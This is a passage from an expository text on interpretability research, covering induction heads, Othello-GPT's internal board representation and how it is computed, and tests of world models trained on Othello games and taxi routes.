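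Another finding suggests that even if the hypothesis is right, much of a large model's advantage in predicting text comes from something other than the copying rule. After the jump, the improvement from the 50th to the 500th token was nearly the same in a tiny two-layer model as in the largest one. The large models gained their whole advantage over the small ones very early in the text, most of it within the first ten tokens, where there is little to copy. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because reducing a loss that's already low may take better methods.

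### How much the rule recovers

Redwood Research tested the two-head account more strictly with causal scrubbing, its method of swapping activations that an explanation treats as interchangeable. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022) reports the tests, which used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Two of the second-layer heads looked like induction heads, and one first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token.

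The researchers looked only at predictions made after certain tokens, chosen because copying helps predict what follows them more than word-pair statistics do. The model's loss on these predictions was 0.160. When the researchers gave the induction heads an unrelated text and the rest of the model the real one, the loss rose to 0.213. An explanation of the induction heads has to account for this difference of 0.053. If it includes every input that matters to the heads, the loss should stay at 0.160 when all their other inputs are computed from the unrelated text.

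The plain account makes three claims, which the researchers tested one at a time and then together:

- What the head copies depends only on the embedding of the token it attends to. This recovered 90% of the effect.
- What the head compares at the current position depends only on the embedding of the current token. This recovered 51%.
- What the head compares at earlier positions depends only on the previous-token head, which always copies from exactly one position back. This recovered 79%.

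All three together recovered 35%. The researchers weren't surprised. They asked some people who had written about induction heads to guess the number, and the guesses were in roughly the right range.

They then added detail step by step:

| Account of the induction heads | Effect recovered |
|---|---|
| Plain account | 35% |
| Adds the first-layer heads' average attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
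| Lets matching use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Same, with the previous-token head and three other first-layer heads left exactly as they are | 91% |
| Lets matching use the last three tokens, and treats the three other heads as attending only to the current token when they describe it | 86% |
| Adds a list of exceptions for the previous-token head | 89% |

The account that recovers 91% is less informative than the one that recovers 89%, because it leaves four heads unexplained. The three other heads mostly attend to copies of the current token. Since all copies have the same embedding, attending to them gives nearly the same result as attending to the current position, and the later accounts use this fact.

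In a model trained on text, the previous-token head's simple rule has exceptions. The tokenizer splits a curly apostrophe into two tokens, and in "I've" the head skips both and attends from "ve" to "I". The head also behaves differently after "a" and "an", and on full stops and the word "to". The researchers wrote these cases down as a short classifier, which they knew was incomplete.

The test behind the 35% concerns the route that information takes, so the figure doesn't show that the heads do something other than copying most of the time. Most first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and so add a predictable transformation of it to the stream, and the induction heads have adapted to that mixture. Removing those contributions worsens the match even when they carry the same information. The figures show that the two-head diagram leaves out much of the circuit, even in a two-layer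 model and on predictions selected to favour it. The recovered share is lower when all tokens are included.

### Which texts produce induction heads

Copying has to help predict the training text, which it does when word pairs repeat. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), two properties of the text matter. *Frequency* is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, and *reliability* is how often the repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In the Brovik example, frequency is how often "Bro" recurs in a text, and reliability is how often "vik" follows it again.

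Aoyama and colleagues first trained small two-layer models on natural web text. Models given no more than 16 tokens at a time never formed induction heads. Longer stretches of text contain more repeated pairs but also differ in other ways, so Aoyama and colleagues kept the length fixed and selected stretches with or without repeats. The heads became stronger as the share of training stretches with a repeated pair increased. No induction heads formed when only 30% of the stretches contained one.

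For finer control, they generated text from the word-pair statistics of real text and set the two properties directly, training 60 models in all. The heads formed above a fairly clear boundary, which they fitted as

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

By this formula, copying has to succeed about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens offer a chance to copy, and about 89% of the time if only 1% do. Reliability matters more than frequency. The heads formed at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, but not at a frequency of 30% and a reliability of 10%, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. Below a certain reliability, copying evidently produces too many wrong predictions for a model to benefit from learning a head.

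The final experiments used entirely artificial languages. When each token was independent of the one before, apart from the imposed repeats, the heads did not reach a high prefix-matching score even with frequency and reliability both at 90%, though other measures showed partial copying. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that a model may not learn to use earlier tokens if the next token depends on the current one only in the repeats. Near the boundary, at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, the heads formed only in models trained on the language most like a natural one. In that language, a few words were very common, most were rare, and words fell into categories.

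These results agree with earlier work on images. Aoyama and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues (2022) found that networks learn more from their context when similar examples appear in bursts.

The time at which the heads form is also predictable. With a batch of B text stretches per training step, each C tokens long, the fitted number of training tokens is about

574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

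The formula gives roughly 0.8 billion tokens for 1,024 stretches of 2,048 tokens. It held for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

The modular-addition networks learned a readable solution because their training set covered a symmetric table evenly. Text is very uneven, but it repeats itself reliably enough for models to learn a copying rule. Part of this reliability comes from the tokenizer, which splits rare words into pieces that nearly always recur together. Aoyama and colleagues note that whole-word tokens might give different results.

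### Larger models and harder repetitions

The plain rule gives no single answer when a token has had two different successors. Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, built sequences full of such cases. For example, if the chunks "b c a" and "c b a" repeat in random order, "c" is followed by "a" in one chunk and "b" in the other, so a head has to take into account what came before "c". In the main experiments, each sequence used eight random tokens in four different orders and repeated each order eight times, for a total of 256 tokens. A harder version also repeated whole groups of chunks.

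Saanum and colleagues tested three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. All three learned to predict the sequences. Among the heads that passed the usual random-token test, those in early layers spread their attention over all earlier successors. As the sequence went on, some in later layers learned to attend to the successor from the right kind of chunk.

The researchers then set the output of every induction head to zero. The 0.5B and 1.5B models fell to chance, while the 3B model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect on any of the models. Olsson and colleagues lacked this kind of causal evidence for models of this size, though the experiment provides it only for artificial sequences, not for ordinary text. The 3B model may have stayed above chance because it has another way to do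 the task, or because the random-token test missed some heads that take part in the copying. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The heads that feed the induction heads also do more than the plain rule requires. In the 1.5B model, one head attends to the previous token at every position, as in the two-head circuit. With this head removed, the next layer's induction head still attended mostly to successors but almost completely lost the ability to pick the right one. If the removed head had passed on only the previous token, the induction head should have stopped finding successors at all. Saanum and colleagues infer that such heads pass context forward step by step, so that later heads can match on more than one token. Linear probes on the outputs of several heads support this, classifying with over 90% accuracy whether the current chunk was of the same type as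 the one before.

There is some evidence that the same heads matter in ordinary sentences. When a text mentioned San Antonio and San Francisco, then hinted at San Antonio and ended in "San", a late induction head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while an early one attended about equally to both. The pattern held over 32 prompts, but these were short and written for the test. Saanum and colleagues also measured only attention, not the effect of removing the heads.

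Other work divides what Olsson and colleagues had attributed to one kind of head among several kinds. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The dual-route model of induction*, distinguish heads that copy tokens from heads that copy concepts. The translation head in the 13-billion-parameter model looks more like a concept head because it has a high matching score and a low copying score, but this is only a guess from those two scores. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which attention heads matter for in-context learning?*, studied few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives a few solved examples of a task and the model has to continue with a new one. According to Aoyama and colleagues, Yin and Steinhardt found that a different set of heads, called function vector heads, perform few-shot learning.

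This is consistent with the earlier ablations, because "in-context learning" has two meanings here. Olsson and colleagues measured how much the loss falls later in a text, and repeated names and phrases contribute heavily to that fall. Few-shot learning, where a model picks up a task from examples, is rarer in ordinary text and may hardly affect the average loss. So induction heads can account for most of the fall in loss in small models without being the main mechanism of few-shot learning in large ones.

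### The copying rule and the four tests

The plain rule easily meets the length criterion, since it fits in one sentence and replaces two tables of 2.5 billion entries each. The version that recovers 89% of the effect is longer because it includes three-token matching, average attention patterns and special cases for apostrophes, but it is still far shorter than a list of cases.

When a sequence of random tokens is repeated, the copying rule predicts the right continuation whatever the tokens are, even if the sequence appears in no training text. On real text, the rule makes a definite prediction only if the current token has appeared before and was followed by the same token each time. Researchers can only estimate how often the rule is right on real text by testing it on samples.

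The contrast with addition is sharpest in replacement tests. Replacing an addition network's logits with the trigonometric formula slightly improved the network's performance. Restricting the induction heads to the inputs named in the plain account loses 65% of their effect, and the refined account still loses 11%. Both restrictions keep the trained weights and only limit what information reaches the two heads, so neither replaces the model's output as the formula did.

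Much more than that 11% is unexplained, because the figure covers only two heads on selected tokens in a model without MLP layers. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and Elhage and colleagues had made little progress in understanding them. They point out that many attention heads interact with MLP layers, so their method can explain less than the remaining third of a large language model.

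## Othello: a readable board computed by many local rules

A program that follows a game of Othello needs a record of the board and a procedure for updating it after each move. To read such a program out of a neural network, researchers have to find both. In the best-known Othello network, the board was easy to read once they had the right labels for it. They only partly understand the procedure, which so far looks like a large collection of narrow rules.

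### The game and the network

Two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. If Black holds D4 and White holds B4 and C4, Black can play A4 and turn both white discs black. A player with no legal move skips a turn.

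In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves. Each token names a square, and there are 60 tokens because the four centre squares are filled before play begins. The lists leave out the colours of the discs, and the network never receives the rules or a picture of the board. This network, Othello-GPT, has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, a residual stream of 512 dimensions and about 25 million parameters.

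The main training set contained 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. (Li and colleagues also trained a network on championship games, which a later section covers.) Because the moves are random, the ideal output gives every legal move the same probability and every illegal move zero. Researchers therefore know the correct output at any point in a game and can compute the correct board with a short program. But they can't test every input as they could for addition, because there are far too many possible games.

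On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether the network had simply memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another one without any games that began with C5. C5 is one of four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still 0.02%. Memorising complete games can't explain that result, though memorising many local patterns could, since the same patterns recur after any opening.

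Learning the game took a lot of data. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven types of language model on the same games. A GPT-2 model that started from random weights predicted illegal moves 26.8% of the time after training on 20,000 random games, 10.4% after 2 million, and less than 0.1% after the full set. We would expect slow improvement like this if a network had to learn many separate rules, some of which rarely apply, but a single rule that is hard to find could also produce it.

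### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Researchers can compute the true board after any move and train a probe to predict the state of each square from the residual stream. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to classify squares as black, white or empty, but these got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%.

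*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that a nonlinear probe can do some computing of its own, so the probe rather than the network may have worked out the board. The control on the untrained network partly addresses this. The same kind of probe got about 25% of the squares wrong there, so it couldn't compute the board from whatever traces of the moves an untrained network preserves.

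In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg removed most of the remaining doubt by relabeling discs as "mine" if they belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if they belonged to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
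| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Linear probes fail on colours because the players alternate. Suppose the network has a direction that is positive for "mine" and negative for "yours". A positive value means a black disc when Black is to move and a white disc when White is to move. A linear probe gives the direction a fixed weight, which can be right on only one player's turns. To get the colour, a probe must combine "mine or yours" with whose turn it is. This is the XOR problem, which a probe with a hidden layer can solve.

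The relative labels also suit the task, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players. Some of the network's attention heads follow the same division, attending only to the current player's earlier moves or only to the opponent's. Multiplication networks had similarly looked unreadable until someone relabelled the numbers by their logarithms. The Othello researchers knew the correct board from the start, but the labels they first used still made it look complicated.

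A high probe score means less if simple information about the input already predicts most of the answer, so *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) recommends comparing every score with what such information can predict. Nanda and colleagues reported that guessing the most common state of each square at each point in the game is right 61.8% of the time, far below the linear probe's 99.6%. But this baseline is easy to beat because it ignores the moves of the particular game. The linear probe was already 90.9% accurate at the first layer they tested, and the rise to 99.6% in later layers is better evidence that the network computes the board.

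The full set of probes uses 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, point out that squares and colours are distinct concepts, so the directions may be related. Their probe reads the board as combinations of a square and a state, which makes the description even shorter.

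### Editing the board inside the network

Probes can't show whether the network uses the board, so Li and colleagues tested this by editing the board in the network's activations. They picked one square, such as E6, and adjusted the activations at the latest move until the nonlinear probe's output for that square changed to a disc of the other colour. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers still had access to information from the original board. If the network uses this internal board to predict moves, those moves should then be legal on the edited board.

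Each test case compared the network's top predictions with the edited board's legal moves, taking as many predictions as there were legal moves. Wrong moves included and right moves missed both counted as errors. Over 1,000 test cases, the edit reduced the average from 2.72 errors per case to 0.12. The method also worked for boards that no legal game can reach, which the network can't have seen in training.

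Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by simply adding vectors to the residual stream. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction at every layer, which left 0.10 errors per case. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

Editing a single layer did not reliably change the network's predictions. Later layers may still read information that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, or they may undo the edit. The experiments show that the network's representation of the board affects its choice of moves, but they do not show that the network stores the board in one place or uses nothing else.

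### Looking for the board without an answer key

These probes all learned from labels giving the true board, but a sparse autoencoder learns without them. It is a separate network that learns to express activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary, and researchers use it to separate features that superposition has mixed together. If the board directions are natural units of the network's computation, a sparse autoencoder ought to find them.

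Researchers tested this in 2024 with a sparse autoencoder of 1,024 features, trained on activations from layer 6 (counting from 0) of an Othello network. Labelled probes identified 180 of the 192 combinations of square and state well, all but the 12 for the centre squares. The autoencoder recovered nine of those 180, and all nine only distinguished an empty square from a full one. The number rose to 33 after the researchers used earlier layers and changed the autoencoder's design.

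The Othello network in this study was fairly weak, and its top prediction was an illegal move about 5% of the time, but another group reported very similar results on the original network. Labelled probes had already shown that the board was there, yet a method without labels recovered only a small part of it. Researchers who didn't already know about boards might well have missed it.

One explanation is that single squares matter less in the later layers, where the network is close to choosing a move. Whether a move is legal depends on a combination of squares, and some of the dictionary's features responded to combinations. One was strongest when all the squares from F2 to F6 were white. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) is more favourable to sparse autoencoders because it found that they give more robust information about compound features, while linear probes mainly detect whatever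 helps with classification. The method may therefore be finding real parts of the computation, but people still have to interpret them.

### From moves to squares

Once a player has used a square, it never becomes empty again, so the network can detect an empty square just by checking that it isn't in the list of moves. Attention heads in the first layer copy earlier moves into the current position, and the vector they write for a square points almost directly away from that square's "empty" direction (average cosine similarity −0.862). A probe for "empty" is 76.8% accurate before these heads and 98.9% accurate just after them.

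Captures are harder, because a disc can be flipped many times. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one case through the network. It found a neuron in layer 1 that moves the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" when a player has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied.

The rule makes sense because A4 is on the edge and D4 is a centre square, which is never empty. If B4 and C4 are also full, a disc played on A4 may well have captured them. The captured discs now belong to the player who just moved, so the next player sees them as "yours".

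An earlier neuron helps enforce the condition on B4. It suppresses the layer-1 neuron unless it receives a signal that B4 has already been played. Three attention heads in the first layer carry that signal.

The rule is sometimes wrong. A4 may have been legal because of a capture in another direction, in which case B4 can still belong to the next player. The neuron fires anyway, and later layers have to correct the result. The neuron also doesn't detect the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The case study suggests that the network adds up many small circuits like this one, but it leaves that generalisation to later work.

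### From squares to legal moves

The case study then examines how the network gets from the board to a legal move. It identifies neurons that respond to a few squares at a time. For example, a neuron in layer 5 responds when F2 is empty, F3 is "yours" and F4 is "mine", and raises the score of F2.

There are 1,036 such patterns, one for each possible combination of starting square, direction and number of captured discs. For 75.2% of them, the team found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that detects the pattern with an F1 score above 0.99. The F1 score combines the share of cases a detector catches with the share of its detections that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised the share of patterns with such a neuron to 90.6%.

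Deleting these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5% on average, but had almost no effect on other squares. In the last layer, deleting them raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons seem to suppress moves. Other neurons respond mainly to how far the game has progressed, which helps because edge and corner squares are more likely to be legal later.

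The team's best guess was that the network has learned a "bag of heuristics": many independent rules that each apply in a narrow range of cases, with outputs that add up to the answer. They could not rule out that the network also uses a compact algorithm. The small effect of deletions is consistent with many overlapping rules, but also with mechanisms that nobody has found.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict the neuron's activation from the true board, the latest move and the squares that move had flipped. They limited each tree to four successive tests. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45%).

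To check that these neurons do what their trees describe, Singh and colleagues picked a pattern that makes a move legal and deleted the neurons that, according to their trees, detect it. Outside the middle of the board, the move's probability dropped below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in 0.76% of cases. The deletions have a fairly specific effect, but in most cases the move kept at least 1% of its original probability, and they conclude that they have not found all the mechanisms involved.

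The trees work best in layers 5 and 6, where the network turns the board into moves, and cover less of layers 0 to 4, where it computes the board. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) found the opposite trend in a network for a 6-by-6 board. Zhang replaced the MLP layers with versions that use only a few of 8,192 features at a time, then matched the features to handmade descriptions of the game. The share of features with an F1 score above 0.99 fell from 58.1% in layer 0 to 1.8% in layer 5.

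Zhang used a different board, different units and a stricter threshold, so comparing the two studies doesn't show which layers are easiest to read. Zhang judged that the handmade descriptions still lacked a suitable concept for 13% to 20% of the features, even though researchers had the rules of the game and every board available.

### Why a compact procedure may be out of reach

A person following the game would get each new board by applying one capture rule to the previous board. A transformer can't do this for a whole game. If it finishes computing the board for move 20 in layer 5, layer 5 at move 21 can't use that board, because it can only read what earlier layers produced at move 20. Layer 6 is the first that can, so the board for move 21 would be ready in layer 6 at the earliest.

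Nanda and colleagues note that a network that updated the board one move at a time, with a layer for each update, would need 60 layers to handle the longest game. Othello-GPT has eight, so it has to work out each board from the list of moves and from partly computed boards at earlier positions. At that stage, a rule that is usually right may be the best information available.

A general rule for captures would also simplify a transformer's computation less than it simplifies a written procedure. A person can apply one rule to any square, but a network has to check all the squares in a single pass. An MLP layer can't move one detector around the board, so it needs separate neurons for separate places, even if they all follow the same template. We don't know whether a cleverer procedure would fit into eight layers. The board can be readable even if the procedure that computes it is unwieldy,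 and an unwieldy procedure doesn't show that training failed to find a better one.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) offers a partly different account. It describes captures with a template in which a given number of "mine" discs lie in a given direction from the new disc, followed by a particular square that is "yours". The labels are those of the next player, so the discs about to flip are still "mine". Because the rules share a common form, they are easier to describe than a collection of unrelated rules.

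According to Singh and colleagues, Maar also found circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to later ones across the whole board, and these are not rules that a decision tree can capture. The network contains information that such circuits could use. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can detect which discs the latest move flipped, with an F1 score of about 97% by layer 5. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one disc changed the predicted moves to fit the altered board better, reducing errors from 1.69 to 0.49 per case.

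The network may use both the local rules and the longer-range circuits, since each study covers only part of it. If the circuits do much of the board tracking, "bag of heuristics" is a better description of how the network chooses moves than of how it tracks the board.

Nanda and colleagues also found signs that the network has more than one way to choose a move. From around move 30, its predictions were sometimes fully correct at an earlier layer than its representation of the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. The pattern held even when they required only 90% of the board to be correct, or only the squares that make the legal moves possible. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so simpler clues may be enough. Yet editing the board representation still worked in these positions, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to use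 the board as well.

### Which boards the network treats alike

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a trained network's outputs to study how it generalises when it learns a new task from a few examples. If the network's model of Othello is organised around boards, it should give the same output for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should be able to give different outputs for different boards.

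Their test assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1. They trained the network further on 100 labelled examples, recorded its predictions on other lists of moves, and repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A board outside the examples has no correct label, so the test measures only which inputs receive matching predictions. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

| Transformer | Same board, same prediction | Different boards, different predictions |
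|---|---|---|
| Started from random weights | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Trained on Othello first | 0.703 | 0.624 |

Learning Othello made the network worse at telling different boards apart and no more consistent about identical ones. Vafa and colleagues then divided the pairs of different boards by whether both boards allowed the same legal moves. The trained network scored 0.625 at telling boards apart when their legal moves differed and 0.458 when they were the same, so it tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves could come next.

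In a related experiment, networks were trained to output the full board. Some of the predicted boards had squares wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had apparently recovered enough of the board to predict the next move, which is all their original training rewarded.

This fits with local rules that go straight from a few squares to a legal move, but it doesn't contradict the probes. The board can be available in the activations even if the network doesn't rely on it when learning something new. The random labels might also be hard to learn even for a network that represents the board well, because two boards that differ in one disc have similar internal representations but get unrelated labels. The test used only openings of up to ten moves, all of them rearrangements of one another.

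Earlier training on Othello helped with more natural tasks. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict whether the board has more black or white discs. One already trained on Othello reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. For comparing the number of Black's discs in the top and bottom halves of the board, accuracy was 96.5% and 85.5%. Both tasks depend on the board and hardly at all on which moves are legal, so the network trained on Othello must have learned something about the board that it could reuse.

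### Several rule sets in one network

If the board is only a by-product of one game's rules, a network that learns two games might develop two unrelated boards. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, tested this with networks of the same size as Othello-GPT, training each on an equal mixture of games with two sets of rules. They combined ordinary Othello with three variants:

- In the first, a capture flips only the two discs at the ends of the trapped line.
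- In the second, captured discs disappear, and a player can move next to any disc of their own.
- In the third, the rules are the usual ones, but the names of the squares are scrambled.

The networks represented the board in mostly the same way for both games. Chawla and colleagues could edit the board in one game with a probe trained on the other, and the edits worked nearly as well as with the matching probe. When the square names were scrambled, the two sets of board directions looked unrelated until they were aligned by a rotation, which brought their cosine similarity to 0.98. Random directions aligned in the same way reached only 0.68, so the network had evidently learned a board that didn't depend on the names of the squares.

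Sharing a board creates a problem when the same moves are legal in two games but lead to different positions. If a move traps three discs in a row, ordinary Othello flips all three, while the first variant leaves the middle one unchanged. Until a later move rules out one of the games, the best prediction mixes the moves each game allows.

Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between these two games to a small circuit. The MLP in layer 4 marks the squares on which the games disagree, and a single attention head in layer 5 passes this signal to the layer 5 MLP. Among moves legal in only one of the games, those from ordinary Othello normally received 48% of the probability. This share rose to 68% when the researchers pushed the circuit towards ordinary Othello and fell to 1% when they pushed it towards the other game. A comparison head in layer 5 had no such effect.

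This part of the procedure has a short description, but it covers only the choice between two sets of rules, not how the network computes either board. The researchers also had an unusual advantage, because they had designed the conflict and knew which squares to check for it.

The second variant shows how much the training distribution matters. Its rules are so permissive that its games soon diverge from ordinary ones. Of 20 million random games, Chawla and colleagues expected only about 19 to be legal in both games after ten moves. For the rare longer sequences that are legal in both, the network kept the ordinary board and largely dropped the other. Probes at layer 5 were about 99% accurate for the ordinary board and 67% for the other. The network maintains a board when that board regularly helps to predict the next move, as the test by Vafa and colleagues would also suggest.

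### Where the network breaks the rules

Othello-GPT's mistakes are further evidence of what it has learned. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, divided illegal moves into three types: moves onto an occupied square, moves that capture nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the other player. The total probability that Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves grew as the game went on and reached 7.1% at move 58.

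This is consistent with the 0.01% error rate that Li and colleagues reported, because that rate counts only the single most likely move. But a program that applied the rules exactly would give illegal moves no probability at any stage. The probability given to illegal moves increases towards the end, where the probes also become less accurate.

Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and the types of violation from one another. Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled violations. It compares how far the activations move between turns with how far they move in legal games. Given one illegal move and one legal one, it ranked the illegal move as more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With features from a sparse autoencoder, this rose to about 75%. The detector is too weak to detect illegal moves reliably, and a correlation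 of this kind doesn't explain what causes the violations.

The illegal moves the network predicts could provide a hard test of the local rules. If the network adds up the outputs of many imperfect rules, the ones researchers have extracted should predict which illegal moves it rates as likely and on which boards. The team that proposed the bag of heuristics suggested studying the errors this way but didn't do so in its first report.

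### The four tests for the board and the procedure

The board easily passes the test of length, because at most 192 directions are enough to read it and the same directions work for any game. The probe is also accurate on new games, although accuracy per square overstates how often it reads the whole board correctly. If its errors were independent, 99.6% accuracy on each of 64 squares would still leave at least one mistake on about 23% of boards.

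The edits are good evidence on replacement, but they change only a few directions and leave the rest of the residual stream in place. A stricter test would give the later layers only the board. They might then perform worse late in the game, when the network sometimes computes the legal moves before it has computed the complete board. The board is therefore a readable and important part of the computation, but we don't know how much other information the computation uses.

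The network's procedure is much less readable than its board. A person can state the rule for legal moves in one sentence, using a template with a square, a direction and a number of discs. The network instead applies the rule with neurons for about a thousand separate patterns, not counting the neurons that compute the board. A list of these patterns would be far shorter than a list of games, but too long for anyone to keep in mind.

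Researchers have checked many of these neurons individually on new boards. They have not yet combined the neurons into a program that predicts the network's output from a list of moves, so they haven't applied the second test to the whole procedure.

Singh and colleagues replaced the well-described neurons across whole layers with the trees' outputs, and the network's predictions remained accurate. Removing the same neurons sharply reduced accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6. But this was only a partial success, because the trees received the true board as input and the other neurons were unchanged. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 have no accurate tree, and coverage is worse in earlier layers, so much of the procedure remains unexplained.

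Othello-GPT shared several advantages with the addition networks, including a single task, a known correct answer and data generated from a rule. But it had far more possible inputs, and Othello has weaker symmetry than the addition table. Rotating or reflecting the board turns a pattern into at most seven others, and a pattern shifted sideways may run off the edge. Researchers knew the true board, so they knew what to look for in the activations, but this didn't make the network's method of computing the board any simpler.

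## Championship Othello, chess and taxi routes: learning from recorded behaviour

Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on random games and a second network with the same architecture on human championship games. Other researchers have made similar comparisons with chess games and taxi routes. Because the rules of the game or the streets of the city stay the same whichever data the network learns from, these studies come close to a controlled test of how the training distribution affects what researchers can read out.

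### Same board, same future

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed two tests of whether a network has recovered the states behind its training sequences. Both use only the network's outputs.

Suppose an Othello game starts with Black on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4. The players can legally open with C5, C6, D6 or with the same moves in reverse order. Both orders lead to the same board, with Black on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5 and White on C6 and E4. After either order, White can play only C4 or E6, and the game can continue in the same ways.

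The compression test checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after two such lists. Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 continuations after the first list, using only moves that the network gave a probability above 1%. The pair failed if any of those moves got 1% or less after the second list.

The distinction test uses pairs of lists that lead to different boards, so some continuations are legal on the first board and illegal on the second. Recall is the share of these continuations that the network accepts after the first list and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the continuations the network accepts after the first list and rejects after the second that are in fact legal only on the first board.

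A program can do well on a test that only checks whether its next move is legal, even if it ignores the board completely. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all the columns are full. A program that always gives the seven columns equal probability makes legal predictions on more than 99% of boards, but its recall on the distinction test is zero.

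### Othello games by experts

Li and colleagues trained one network on about 112,000 championship games and another on 20 million random ones. The table combines their results with those of Vafa and colleagues, who tested the same two networks.

| Measure | Untrained | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top prediction is illegal | 93.29% | 5.17% | 0.01% |
| Squares misread by the best linear probe | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
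| Squares misread by the best nonlinear probe | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Compression | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction, precision | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction, recall | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The linear probes used black and white as labels instead of the "mine" and "yours" of Nanda and colleagues, so their results understate how much of the board can be read from the network. The nonlinear probe's error rate of 9.4% means about six wrong squares per board, compared with about one for random games. These figures already show a considerable gap between the two networks, although Vafa and colleagues write that the networks perform similarly on earlier tests.

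Vafa and colleagues also had each network play whole games using its top predictions, but replaced some of its moves with random legal ones. Without replacements, all the games were legal. When each move had a 1% chance of being replaced, 66% of the championship network's games stayed legal. At that rate, about 55% of 60-move games would contain no replacements, so most of the games with one must have included an illegal move. With a 10% chance, 5% of the championship network's games stayed legal, compared with 97% for the network trained on random games.

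The championship network made only legal moves when it played games by itself, even though 5.17% of its predictions on real championship games were illegal. If those errors were spread evenly, only about 4% of 60-move games would be free of them. Presumably, its own top moves kept it on lines that experts often play, where it makes few mistakes.

The compression and distinction scores are partly unfair to a network that predicts expert moves. Experts avoid bad moves, so even a perfect predictor of their play would give many legal moves a probability below 1%, and the tests would count those moves as rejected. It could also fail the compression test even if it tracks the board correctly, because the order of earlier moves may indicate how strong the players are, which helps predict their next move. In random games, every legal move is equally likely whatever came before. Vafa and colleagues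 also took their test positions from random games, so many of the openings would be unlike those in the championship network's training data. The test with replaced moves is stronger evidence, because a network passes it if its top prediction is legal, whatever probabilities it gives the other moves.

Li and colleagues also edited one square at a time in each network's internal board and measured the effect on the top prediction. In the network trained on random games, the prediction depended almost entirely on the squares that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as we'd expect if it predicts good moves. A short rule for legality would therefore leave much of that network's output unexplained, even if we could read its board perfectly.

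### Three kinds of taxi route

Vafa and colleagues' main example used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers on routes written as a start, a destination and a series of compass directions. One set of routes followed the shortest paths between the endpoints of real taxi rides. Another used shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, to imitate traffic. The third consisted of random walks. None of the routes recorded the turns a driver actually made, so they are only a partial substitute for natural data.

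| Measure | Shortest paths | Altered shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Top prediction is legal | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Linear probe finds the intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
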